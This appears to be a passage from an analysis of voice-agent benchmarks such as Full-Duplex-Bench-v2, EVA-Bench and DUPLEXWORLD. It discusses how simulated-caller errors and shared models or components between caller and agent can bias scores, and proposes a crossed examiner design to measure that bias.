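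The omission matters less in this benchmark than it would in others, because its caller doesn't systematically interrupt. The caller's settings still affect the conversation, because the caller replies eagerly and keeps talking when the agent talks over it. An agent that starts too early therefore always has to compete with it.

Repeating faulty calls can also favour a confusing agent. If an agent's unclear questions cause the caller to leave out information, the benchmark discards those calls and keeps the ones in which the caller coped. Publishing the rejection rate for each agent would show whether this is a serious problem.

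Bhosale and colleagues, by contrast, measure whether the simulated user kept to its goal but never let the result change the agent's score. Before scoring, they determine whether the agent, the simulated user or the test program caused each unusual run, and they repeat runs in which the infrastructure failed. Their only check before the tests is whether the agent's detector can pick up each synthetic voice, so it doesn't cover timing either.

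This approach gives confusing agents no advantage, but a good agent can fail a task because of the caller's mistake. Running each scenario five times reduces the effect of a mistake the caller makes once, but not of one it makes every time. Reporting scores both with and without the faulty calls would be better than choosing one, since a large difference would show that the caller's mistakes affected the scores.

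### The same model on both sides

In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2*, GPT-Realtime is both the Examiner and one of the three models under test. As a test subject, it shares the Examiner's timing and may also use similar wording, which could make the Examiner easier for it to talk to than for the other two models.

GPT-Realtime got the best instruction-following scores in all eight combinations of task type and pace. But Moshi got the best turn-taking score in three of the eight, including both paces of entity tracking. If GPT-Realtime benefited greatly from talking to a partner that shares its timing, the benefit should appear first in its turn-taking scores. It probably leads in the other scores more because it is a stronger model, though the results can't rule out some benefit from the familiar partner.

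Using each model in both roles would separate these explanations. Suppose that two models, A and B, get these scores:

| | Examiner is A | Examiner is B |
|---|---|---|
| Model under test is A | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Model under test is B | 2.9 | 3.3 |

A scores higher than B with either Examiner, but each model scores higher when it is also the Examiner. A gets 4.0 instead of 3.8, and B gets 3.3 instead of 2.9. If the benefit is the same for both, it is the average of these two differences, or 0.3 points. The estimate holds even if one model is a harsher Examiner than the other, because the harsher Examiner lowers both models' scores.

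A model doesn't always benefit from talking to a copy of itself. Raon-SpeechChat, for example, often drifted out of its role when Kim and colleagues paired it with one.

The simulated caller and the system under test can also share only some of their parts. The caller in *EVA-Bench* runs on ElevenAgents, a platform for voice agents, and so does one of the systems under test. Both use the same speech recognizer and closely related synthetic voices. The recognizer might be unusually good at understanding voices from its own company, which would help the agent transcribe names and codes correctly. That agent completed 74% of its tasks, the most of the seven cascaded systems. Across those seven, task completion correlated at 0.93 with how accurately they transcribed such details. But the recognizer may be good with any voice, and a test with another company's voices would show which explanation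 is right.

Using models from the same company for the caller and the agent doesn't necessarily help either. In *DUPLEXWORLD*, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed more tasks when an Anthropic model wrote the caller's words than when an OpenAI model did. Bhosale and colleagues made this comparison with only one agent, so it doesn't show whether changing the caller would change the agents' ranking. To find out, they would need to run all five agents with each caller.
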